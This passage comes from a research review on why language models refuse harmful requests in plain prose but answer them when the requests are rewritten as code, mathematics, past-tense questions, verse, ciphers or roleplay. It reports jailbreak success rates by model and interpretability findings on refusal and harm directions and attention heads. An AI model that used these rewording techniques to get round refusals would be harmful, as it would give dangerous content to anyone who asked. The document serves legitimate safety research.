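In the May study, the three deep rewritings succeeded less often on OpenAI's newer models. On HarmBench, they succeeded 50% to 60% of the time on GPT-4o-Mini, 15% to 31% on GPT-5-Mini and 13% to 32% on GPT-5. The improvement was smaller on JailbreakBench, where the ranges were 53% to 70% for GPT-4o-Mini, 25% to 57% for GPT-5-Mini and 25% to 52% for GPT-5. The newer models are better at mathematics than GPT-4o-Mini, so weaker comprehension can't explain the improvement.

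Google's models did not show the same progress. Deep rewriting succeeded 50% to 65% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 59% to 67% on Gemini 3 Flash, and the success rate for plain requests rose from 4.4% to 16.4%. Only the results for OpenAI's models support Zhang and colleagues' claim that newer models are substantially more robust.

None of these models is current. The success rate of the 2024 code technique had already fallen below 10% on GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest newer measurement, but it uses neither code nor mathematics. It tested 31 models with harmful requests restyled as literary or scholarly prose. The plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the restyled ones between 36.8% and 64.7%, depending on the style. The rate for restyled requests was 9.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.6% on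 Claude Opus 4.6, 30.2% on GPT-5.4 and 73.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The rates are probably somewhat overstated, because Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark an answer as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. That instruction can't explain the difference between 9% and 73%, since the same judges rated every model. It also applied to the plain requests, where the rate was still below 4%.

A developer's newer models aren't always safer than its older ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 33.7% for Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, which was higher than Gemma 2's. Gemma 4 had the lowest rate of the three, at 12.3%. A model's release date is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle harmful requests in an unfamiliar form, and the large differences between companies suggest that a developer's training methods matter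 more.

### Changes of tense and style

Rewording a request can weaken refusal even without code or mathematics, which suggests that they do not pose a special problem. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of 100 direct requests. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the requests as questions about the past, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of twenty attempts succeeded for 88% of the requests, or 65% under a stricter judge. The rewording kept the same subject and added no notation or instructions.

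Questions about the future also weakened refusal, but less than questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 61% of the future-tense requests when each was tried up to twenty times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 53% of requests in the past tense and 5% in the future tense. Both versions are in ordinary English and equally close to the original request, so distance from the original can't explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more hypothetical requests than historical ones, or that models treat questions about the past as less harmful.

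Asking how people once did something is not quite asking for instructions, so this rewording changes the aim of the request as well as its form. A historian might ask such a question in good faith. But the judges often found the answers detailed enough to count as harmful, so the third sense of "the same request" (a good answer would be equally useful) often still applied.

Tense still mattered for much newer models. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and in Hausa, a West African language with relatively little training data. Across the three models and both languages, 40.0% of answers were safe when requests were in the present tense, 15.6% in the past tense and 57.2% in the future tense. The present-tense figure is very low for models of this quality, probably because some requests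 were milder, such as those about cheating in exams, and models are more willing to discuss them. The differences between tenses are more informative than any single figure.

Verse also weakens refusal. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that harmful requests in verse succeeded much more often than the same requests in prose in every model family it tested. This was true of human-written poems and of 1,200 requests that the researchers converted to verse by a standard procedure. Small and large models from the same family responded differently, and more capable models were not reliably more robust.

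The original wording can also disappear without any change of style. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a test in which a model must infer a harmful aim from fragments scattered through a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model always refused when the text stated the aim outright, but refused less reliably when they had to infer it. The text contained no unfamiliar notation, so this result suggests that losing the original wording can weaken refusal by itself.

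### Translation

Translation changes nearly every word of a request, but it weakens refusal much less in capable models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares harmful requests in English with translations and with versions adapted to local cultures. The attack success rates of Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, two leading families of open models, stayed near or below 1% throughout one of its two collections of requests. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was low partly because it refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B had low rates on the other collection, HarmBench, without refusing as many harmless requests. More permissive models were still easier to attack in other languages than in English.

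Galisai and colleagues tested the same two models on harmful requests restyled as elaborate English prose. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 59.5% of the requests and Qwen3.5-27B to 29.3%. The difference from the earlier results is very large, though the comparison is rough because the requests and judges were different. Both models often failed to refuse the restyled requests, even though they could refuse requests in other languages.

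*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) also found only a small effect of language. It scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. For 12 models, the average score on a mixture of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese was 0.03 lower than on English alone. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores in every language, but only because their services blocked every prompt before it reached the model.

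These are all widely used languages. In Hausa, Said and Sani found mixed results. GPT-5.1 was safe in 45% of cases in English and 31% in Hausa, while Claude Opus 4.5 was safe in 37% in English and 45% in Hausa, an increase they attribute to refusals made out of uncertainty. Averaged over the three models, the rates were 36% in English and 34% in Hausa, a much smaller difference than the one between tenses. The severe failures in Tajik and Yoruba described earlier came from smaller models, and poor comprehension may partly explain them.

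### Whether distance from prose predicts failure

Mismatched generalization predicts more failures as a request moves further from the safety data, which most researchers take to mean further from ordinary prose. The best evidence for this is still Ren and colleagues' finding that the failure rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as coding tasks looked less like sentences. The other comparisons mostly go against it. A request full of mathematical symbols looks much less like prose than a question in the past tense, yet surface rewriting into symbols barely raised the average attack success rate, while changing the tense raised it greatly. The theory also predicts more failures in Japanese than in English verse, because Japanese is much further from English training examples.

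A defender of the prediction can answer that what matters is how far a request is from the safety data, not how far it is from prose. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take this view, arguing that models represent a concept similarly in different languages, so refusals learned in English carry over, whereas the past and present tenses need separate representations and so separate examples. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the companies' safety data.

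The results fit better with the simpler idea that refusal weakens most when the new version no longer openly asks for the harmful content. Translating a request or scattering symbols through it leaves the request explicit. Recasting it as a proof, a question about history or a piece of literary analysis makes the request indirect, though a full answer would still contain the harmful content. On this view, deep rewriting into mathematics is one of many ways to make a request indirect, and mathematical notation has no special effect.

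This explanation came after the results, so it still needs to be tested, and some evidence doesn't fit it. Tülu refused far fewer harmful requests when they were written in bold mathematical letters, although each one still asked for the same thing. The coding tasks in the 2024 study also kept the words of the request, and they worked very well on the models of the time. Both attacks added instructions, which could explain both results.

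Researchers could separate these causes by adding two tests to the May study. They could send the plain requests with the instructions that accompanied the deep rewritings, and send the mathematical problems with the original request restated beside them in English. If models refused in both cases, the loss of an explicit request would be the likely cause. If they complied with the plain requests, the instructions would be the cause. Each version would also need a harmless counterpart.

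## Whether the model still recognizes the harm

When a model refuses a harmful request in prose but answers the same request written as code or mathematics, the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have misread the new version, understood it without recognizing the harm, or recognized the harm and answered anyway.

If a model answers a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm, developers have to extend what it recognizes. If it recognizes the harm and still answers, they have to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by measuring the model's activations and, in some experiments, changing them.

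### How researchers compute a direction

Researchers usually find a direction as Wang and colleagues did for each language, by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If H is the set of harmful prompts, B the set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activation for prompt x at a chosen layer and word position, the direction is

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(x) over H − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over B

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. Features that vary at random within each set tend to average out, so r points from a typical harmless prompt toward a typical harmful one. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has length one. The projection r̂·h(x) is a single number that measures how far a prompt's activation lies along the direction.

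Removing the direction, as Wang and colleagues did, sets this projection to zero. Adding the direction gives h′ = h + αr̂, where α sets the strength. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers each, with harmless prompts averaging (1, 2) and harmful ones (1, 5). Then r is (0, 3) and r̂ is (0, 1). A prompt with the activation (4, 5) has a projection of 5. Removing the direction changes its activation to (4, 0), and adding it with α = 2 changes the original activation to (4, 7).

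Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested both interventions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Without intervention, the chat models they studied refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and word position, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. These are causal tests, because the researchers changed the activations and then observed what the models did.

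Later research suggests that a single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ. Refusals based on safety or content policy resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of tasks that a model can't do or that the user hasn't specified properly. Yet steering a model along any of these directions led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. A low projection on one direction therefore doesn't prove that a model has no tendency to refuse.

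The choice of prompts matters too. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes comparing prompts that a model refused with prompts that it didn't. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and few harmless ones, so either comparison can mix recognizing harm with deciding to refuse.

### Separating harm from refusal

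In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated recognizing harm from refusing by measuring activations at two positions. Chat software adds a few fixed formatting tokens after each request to mark where the answer should begin. Arditi and colleagues had taken their direction from these tokens. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of harmful and harmless prompts but took the activations at the last token of the request itself, and got a different direction. They interpret it as a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model recognizes harm, while the direction from the formatting tokens tracks whether it is about to refuse.

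*Minionese* reports interventions showing that the harmfulness and refusal directions belong to separable mechanisms, and that a model can still register a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. The cooking assistant would have one internal signal for nuts and another for giving a warning, and an unusual recipe could switch off the warning signal without affecting the nut signal.

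*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the two directions are at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most alike around layer 12 and diverged increasingly in the late layers. The paper found the same general structure in five model families, although the two directions were less distinct in some, such as Mistral.

### The two signals in a coding task

Chua and colleagues then measured both signals for successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. One jailbreak gave the model a persona to play, another used a second model to reword the request, and the third was the coding task that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2024. The results for the coding task are direct evidence about requests written as code.

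The table shows the pattern in a late layer of the Llama model.

| Type of request | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prose | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful prose | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording by a second model | Below harmless prose | High | High |
| Coding task | Low | Low | Moderate |

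The Llama model's activations on the coding tasks were similar to those on harmless prose, and the harm signal stayed near zero in every layer. The persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Taken at face value, these results mean that the model recognized the harm behind the persona but not in the coding tasks, so the two jailbreaks worked for different reasons.

On Qwen, the coding task again looked like harmless prose. The persona result was less clear because both signals stayed moderate to high.

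To measure the signals during the answer, the researchers needed examples of harmful answers. The models normally refuse to give these, so the researchers removed the refusal direction to get them. They then computed new directions from the average activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing answers. With the persona and the rewording, both signals came back strongly as the model wrote. Chua and colleagues think this was too late to change the course of the answer.

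A weaker signal returned with the coding task, but the paper is inconsistent about how weak it was. Its main comparison shows moderate levels of both the harm and refusal signals. But a layer-by-layer profile shows the refusal signal turning negative in Llama's late layers, and the limitations section says the models treated the coding task as fully harmless throughout. The safest reading is that some of the harm signal returned and little or none of the refusal signal did.

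These results are only projections. Chua and colleagues did not raise the harm signal during a coding task to see whether the model would then refuse, so they have not shown that the low signal caused the harmful answers. The projection is also an unreliable guide to what the model will do, since Llama answered the reworded requests even though its refusal signal was high.

Directions computed from prose could also miss harm in code, because the model might register it along another direction or at a position other than the last token. Chua and colleagues suggest including attacks written as code among the prompts used to compute the directions. Measuring harmless requests inside the same coding task would also help. If they had the same projections as the harmful ones, the model would not be distinguishing the two along these directions. If the harmful requests had even slightly higher projections,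 some recognition would remain, and much of the drop would come from the coding format itself.

After the researchers trained both models to tie harm and refusal together, the coding task remained the hardest of four attacks to block. This could be because the harm signal was missing or weak, which would leave the training little to work with, but the result would be the same if the directions failed to detect harm in code.

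### The heads that start a refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition of harm into refusal. Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Frank studied Phi-4-mini, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

The experiments paired each harmful or politically sensitive prompt with a harmless one that had similar wording. For Qwen, the first prompt in each pair was about a politically sensitive subject in China. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 was paired with one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. In the other experiments, most of the harmful requests came from HarmBench.

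Frank's main causal test was activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Let s be the sensitive or harmful prompt, c its harmless counterpart, and y the beginning of the model's answer to c. Let ℓ(p) be the average negative log probability of the tokens in y after prompt p, so that a larger value means the model is less likely to write y. The gap between the two prompts is G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). For each head, Frank computed

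necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / G

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / G

using averages over all the pairs. A necessity of 100% would mean that replacing this one head's activation made the harmless answer as likely after the sensitive prompt as after the harmless one. A sufficiency of 100% would mean that the head's activation from the sensitive prompt could produce the whole difference.

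In each model, Frank identified one "gate" head that scored well on both measures. Later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, strengthen the signal toward refusal. To check this order, Frank disabled the gate and measured how much each of several later heads still contributed to refusal.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
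| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are small but unlikely to be due to chance. For the Qwen gate, none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data gave a combined score as high as the real one. That head also attended mainly to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts, whereas it attended to punctuation in the harmless counterparts. But Frank patched only ten of Qwen's heads, chosen by earlier screening, so there could be other gates.

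A gate also does not control refusal by itself. People judged a sample of 33 of Phi's answers to harmful requests in each condition. The model refused all 33 requests in its normal state and 32 when Frank disabled the gate. When Frank disabled ten heads spread across several layers, it refused only 8. In Gemma, disabling several bands of heads at once lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29.

### What a cipher does to the gate

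Frank next rewrote requests in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, to test how the change in form affects the gate. The models had to learn the cipher from examples in the prompt. Each model received 120 requests, which were political for Qwen and harmful for the other two.

The detection signal in the table is a projection onto a direction that separates sensitive or harmful prompts from harmless ones. For this test, Frank measured how necessary and sufficient the gate was by its effect on that kind of internal signal, rather than on the probability of an answer.

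| Model | Fall in detection signal | Fall in gate's necessity | Fall in gate's sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 70% | 35% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 99% | 86% |

In Phi, the greatest loss was at the start of the chain, where the gate's direct contribution to refusal fell by 78%. The strongest amplifier's contribution fell by 26%, and one head in a much later layer kept its contribution. A test on Qwen with only eight prompts found that base64 and look-alike Chinese characters similarly weakened the detection signal.

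The falls in the detection signal are hard to interpret. Qwen's average score for sensitive requests fell 66%, from 142.3 in plain text to 48.5 in the cipher. Harmless prompts averaged 110.5 in plain text, so the drop was about three times the original difference between sensitive and harmless prompts. The cipher must have lowered the score for reasons unrelated to the subject of the request, so the 66% drop does not show how much recognition Qwen lost. A better measure would be the difference between sensitive and harmless requests when both are in the cipher.

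In Phi, some of the harm signal seems to return after the gate's layer. Requests in the cipher looked harmless at that layer, but their scores rose above those of harmless prompts in layers 24 to 29. Frank interprets this as the signal arriving too late for the gate to use. This is plausible, because a model has to decode a cipher before it can represent the text's meaning, and that takes several layers even for ordinary text. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that the harm signal for plain harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero for about the first 8 of 32 layers, then rose steadily.

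Frank warns that the late signal might come from processing a cipher rather than from working out what the request means. The evidence that the signal returns is even weaker in Qwen. The score for requests in the cipher rose between layers 17 and 35, but at layer 35 it was still less than half the average for harmless prompts, so the rise shows little about whether the model recognizes the harm.

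The models mostly responded to the cipher by decoding the text or treating it as a puzzle. Similarly, Bin Safi found that off-topic answers replaced most of the refusals when requests were written in altered scripts. Frank's experiment helps explain why refusal disappears, but it doesn't explain successful jailbreaks.

### Attempts to restore refusal

If a cipher prevents refusal by keeping the gate from getting the information it needs, supplying that information should restore refusal. Frank tested this by copying the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request into the run with the cipher, at the last token of the prompt. In Phi, refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120. This is the most direct causal evidence on a reformulated request in any of these experiments, although an automatic rule counted the refusals and nobody checked them by hand.

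The result shows that the later parts of Phi's refusal mechanism still worked under the cipher. It does not show that Phi recognized the harm in the encoded text, because the information about harm came from the plain-text run. Frank also compares the patched runs only with unpatched ones. Copying in the gate's activation from a harmless request would have helped check whether the refusals depended on harm or were a reaction to the patch itself.

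Restoring the gate brings back almost half of the refusals under a cipher, which seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on Phi, where disabling the gate on plain-text requests removed only one refusal out of 33. The most likely explanation is that other heads carry the same information in plain text and can compensate when the gate is disabled. The cipher weakens those heads as well, so restoring any one of them could make a large difference.

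In Qwen, the same patch restored no refusals, and neither did patching groups of 3, 6 or 10 heads. But by the automatic rule, Qwen rarely refused these political questions even in plain text (9 refusals out of 120), so there was little to restore. The rule was strict, since two people who read the same answers counted 22 and 44 refusals. The Qwen result is weak evidence that restoration fails, because the baseline was so low and the patches changed attention heads at only one position.

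Frank also added the detection direction, at two strengths, to activations for requests in the cipher, but the type of answer didn't change. Frank mentions concurrent work on similar components by Yin, Han and Li (2026), who study attention heads that jailbreaks suppress and others that remain active.

### Recognition depends on comprehension

A model can't recognize harm in text it can't read. The best demonstration comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), in which He, Sel and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful biological requests from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the probes on text in five ciphers that the model couldn't read. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

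The scores in the five ciphers were between 57% and 67%. The researchers then trained the model to read each cipher, using ordinary conversations in the cipher and lessons on how to decode it. They did not retrain the probes, but the scores rose to between 96% and 99%, close to the main probe's 99.9% on plain text.

After this training, harmful text in a cipher produced activations similar enough to those for harmful plain text that the old probes still worked. This supports the view that a model represents meaning separately from form, at least once it can read the form well. Translation gave a similar result. A probe trained only on English scored 99.88% on English text and 99.66% on text in other languages.

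The probes may partly detect the subject instead of the harm. In one of the main test sets, the harmless examples came from ordinary chats, which seldom discuss dangerous biology. He and colleagues also built a set of clearly harmless prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that contained alarming biological terms. All the probes did worse on this set. If a probe detects dangerous biology in a cipher, that is still useful evidence that the model understands the text, but weaker evidence that it recognizes harmful intent.

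In an experiment by Li, Sovrano and colleagues, Llama-3-8B learned to read an invented encoding well but gave harmful answers to about 40% of the harmful requests written in it. If its activations behaved like those in the probe study, the model recognized the harm in many of those requests and answered anyway. This is an inference, because the two studies used different encodings and slightly different models. Measuring both probe scores and refusals in the same model would help check it.

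Poor comprehension may also explain part of Frank's results. The three models had at most 8 billion parameters and had to learn the cipher from a few examples, so they may have read it badly. In a model trained on the cipher, the detection signal might be strong by the time it reached the gate.

When a harmful request is written as code, better comprehension does not seem to be enough to make a model refuse it. Chua and colleagues found that the coding task succeeded as an attack 35% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 69% of the time on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They attribute the higher rates on larger models to a better understanding of the attacks. The success rates don't show whether the larger model also recognized the harm, but if it did, that did not prevent most of the harmful answers.

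### Recognition without refusal

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can register harm and still answer. It studies FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that saves computation by skipping some layers. Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and by layer 16 it ranked them correctly 94.6% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 detected harm but the model still gave a harmful answer.

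That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary models, because skipping layers had already made this model much less safe. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time, compared with 8% for the full version. Li and Harris also don't say how many of the 200 prompts got harmful answers in total, so we don't know what share of those answers came even though the model recognized the harm. The examples they publish are all in prose.

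The researchers then tested whether later layers affect what the model does with this information by running the same prompt with one later layer either used or skipped. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 cases and left the refusal unchanged in 170. In one other case, restoring a layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. A single later layer can therefore, in rare cases, determine whether the model refuses after it has registered the harm.

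Another test involved copying an activation from a harmful request into a harmless request for a tutorial on finding and repairing security flaws. The model first wrote that it couldn't provide tutorials, then outlined how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect. This result fits the idea that refusal is separate from the model's understanding of the task, but it is only one example.

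Reasoning models can stop heading toward a refusal even later. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it throughout the model's reasoning about harmful prompts. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-protected models showed little or no drop.

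Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10% in poorly protected models, which is causal evidence that those heads were suppressing refusal. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. Restating a coded request in plain words may therefore not protect a reasoning model, because its tendency to refuse can still fall afterward. However, the study used harmful requests and jailbreaks in natural language. Its probe also measured the tendency to refuse, and the researchers inferred from this that the model had recognized the harm.

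Frank reports a similar gap between recognition and behavior for political subjects. In a companion study of four models, probes identified politically sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy, even on topics that the probes had not seen in training. But Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88% of the time, and no model mostly refused. All four models encoded the subject's sensitivity, so the differences in their responses presumably came from their training.

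### The forms these studies cover

Most of the causal experiments used requests written in prose, and the study of the coding task took measurements but did not include a causal experiment.

| Form of request | Is there a harm signal? | Causal tests of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, including personas | Often, even when the model gives a harmful answer | Several, on directions, heads and layers |
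| Other languages | Yes, in the one probe study | Removing or adding refusal directions |
| Character ciphers | Weak when the model reads the cipher badly, strong after training | Patching one gate, with partial success in Phi |
| A coding task | Little while the model reads, somewhat more as it answers | None in these studies |
| Deep rewriting as mathematics | Not measured in these studies | None in these studies |

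The evidence for code comes from one technique and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It suggests that the models missed the harm rather than recognizing it and answering anyway, but directions taken from prose can't establish this. Models read code fluently, so comprehension should be a much smaller obstacle than it is with the ciphers, and the cipher results may not carry over. Even so, the harm signal in the coding task was close to zero.

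Deep rewriting can make a low harm signal ambiguous. If researchers found a low signal for a harmful request recast as a set theory problem, the model might have failed to recognize what the problem was about. Or the rewriting might have removed the harm from the text, as the abstract version of the picnic request removed the picnic, in which case a low signal would be correct.

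## What a mechanistic diagnostic would need to show

A model that answers a harmful request in a new form may have misread it, missed the harm, or recognized the harm and answered anyway, and this last failure can happen in three ways. Suppose a school trains a cooking assistant to decline every recipe that contains nuts. The assistant declines a plain request for a walnut cake. When someone recasts the request as a problem about sets of ingredients, it solves the problem and so gives the recipe. There are five rival explanations:

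1. The assistant didn't understand the request. It handled the symbols correctly without working out that they described a walnut cake.
2. It understood that the problem described a walnut cake but didn't register that the rule about nuts applied.
3. It registered the nuts too late, after the layers that start a refusal had done their work or after it had begun to answer.
4. It registered the nuts in time, but this didn't make it any more likely to refuse.
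5. It did become more likely to refuse, but the pull of solving the problem was stronger.

The recipe looks the same under each of these explanations, so researchers need other measurements to tell the explanations apart. The table gives the main predictions for a harmful request that a model refuses in plain text but answers in a new form. "Harm signal" and "refusal signal" mean readings of the model's activations, compared with those for matched harmless requests in the same form.

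| What went wrong | Comprehension | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Copying signals from the plain-text run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not understood | Poor | As low as for harmless requests | Low | The harm signal restores refusal |
| Not recognized as harmful | Good | As low as for harmless requests | Low | The harm signal restores refusal |
| Recognized too late | Good | Rises only in late layers or during the answer | Low when the answer begins | The harm signal restores refusal if copied into early layers |
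| Recognized but not turned into refusal | Good | High in time | Low | The harm signal changes little, but the refusal signal restores refusal |
| Refusal outweighed by the task | Good | High in time | High | Neither changes much, but weakening the task restores refusal |

Only the comprehension test distinguishes a model that misread the request from one that read it correctly but missed the harm. But a good score shows only that a model can understand the request, since the models in Bin Safi's study often didn't use their understanding when answering.

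The explanations can also be true together. If half of a set of requests produced a strong harm signal and the other half produced none, the average would look as if the signal were weakened in all of them. Researchers therefore need results for individual requests as well as averages.

There is good evidence that similar behavior can have different internal causes. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered the weights of two open models in three ways, each of which raised the harmfulness of their answers to near the maximum on a five-point scale. Models rewarded for harmful answers still judged the requests to be violations when asked, while models trained on examples of harmful answers mostly did not. An instruction to reflect on safety cut the reward-trained Qwen model's harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0, but the example-trained model's score fell only from 4.8 to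 4.1. On Llama, the two scores fell by similar amounts, to 2.7 and 2.5, so a model's response to one remedy does not reliably identify the cause by itself.

### Two failures in ordinary English

The clearest case of recognition without refusal comes from roleplay. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, surrounded harmful requests with a persona, a scenario and instructions, but left the requests themselves in plain English. They measured how much the activations for harmful and harmless requests still differed under roleplay, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means as large a difference as without roleplay.

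The difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of requests that the models stopped refusing, but was only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens where the answer begins. For requests that the models continued to refuse, it was 0.26 to 0.30 at those tokens. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading, but much less of that difference remained when they started to answer.

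*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a different attack, which supplies the opening words of the model's answer. At full strength, it worked on nearly every request. A weaker version produced 41 refusals and 29 harmful answers. The strength of the harm signal modestly predicted which requests the model refused, scoring between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. We would expect this pattern if the model's recognition of harm competes with its tendency to continue the answer.

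That pull doesn't seem to depend on safety training. When Kwon blocked a base model's attention to the supplied words early in its answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other words left the rate at 64%. Coding tasks may exert a similar pull, but nobody has run this test on them.

### The probe result that Zhang and colleagues withdrew

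Most claims that a model "recognized" harm rely on a probe, but a probe can score almost perfectly without detecting harm. Zhang and colleagues found this in their own work and reported it in September 2026 in the supplement to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

One study tested whether look-alike characters destroy a model's information about harm or leave it intact but unused. It fitted a harm direction to activations from plain-text requests, then applied that direction, without refitting, to the same requests written in look-alike characters. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models. Taken at face value, this meant the models still recognized the harm but did not use that information when deciding whether to refuse.

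But they had fitted the direction on every request in the collection and tested it on altered versions of those requests. When a model can read look-alike characters, its activations for the altered and original requests are close. The probe could therefore succeed by matching each altered request to one in its training data and returning that request's label. A program trained on photographs of 200 people to tell teachers from pupils would have the same problem if it were tested on the same 200 people in hats.

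Zhang and colleagues withdrew the result after repeating the test on requests that they had kept out of the fitting. The scores fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each was lower than the same model's score on unseen requests in plain text. With the amount of training data held equal, including the test requests in it raised scores by 0.19 to 0.38.

Two standard checks had missed the error. One shuffles the labels to test whether a score could have arisen by chance, but a probe that identifies individual requests passes because it scores far above chance. The other sets a baseline using encodings that the model cannot read, on the assumption that any signal there must come from something other than content. In those encodings, the activations no longer resemble those for the original requests, so the probe can't match them and the baseline comes out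 low. This check is least able to detect the error in encodings that the model reads well, where the error is largest.

Testing probes on a whole category of prompts left out of training catches this kind of mistake. Frank found that probes for politically sensitive prompts could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on arbitrary labels. On the left-out category, the probes for political sensitivity stayed accurate, while those trained on arbitrary labels fell to chance.

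The lower scores don't settle the original question either. Zhang and colleagues think the scores point toward a weakened representation of harm, but they don't claim this because they had only 100 requests of each kind and no causal test. Their harmful requests were also longer, averaging 86 characters compared with 74 for the harmless ones. Length alone separated the two sets with a score of 0.654, which is better than the lowest corrected probe score.

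### Requests and measurements

A diagnostic needs harmful and harmless requests, each in three versions: plain text, the template control, and the full reformulation. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the surrounding instructions from that of the new form. Including harmless requests makes it possible to distinguish sensitivity to harm from a reaction to the format.

The harmless requests have to match the harmful ones in topic, phrasing and length. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless partner for each harmful request by hand, but still found that one partner was harmful and another was garbled. For deep rewriting, someone must also confirm that the rewritten request is still harmful, because if it isn't, a low harm signal is correct.

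Researchers should measure comprehension on both the harmful and the harmless requests, since a model that understands one set less well may refuse it more for that reason alone. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) sensibly leaves Llama-3.1-8B out of its base64 test because the model can't decode base64. Zhang and colleagues used an early scoring rule that counted a nearly perfect decoding as a failure if one word was wrong, and correcting it changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". Deep rewriting leaves no original wording to decode, so researchers would have to ask the model what the problem is about.

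Probes should be tested on requests they were not trained on, preferably from a different source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other collections. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests from AdvBench an average score of 0.97, but unsafe requests from another collection only 0.49. A low score on a harmful request written as code could likewise result from the probe generalizing poorly while the model still recognizes the request as harmful.

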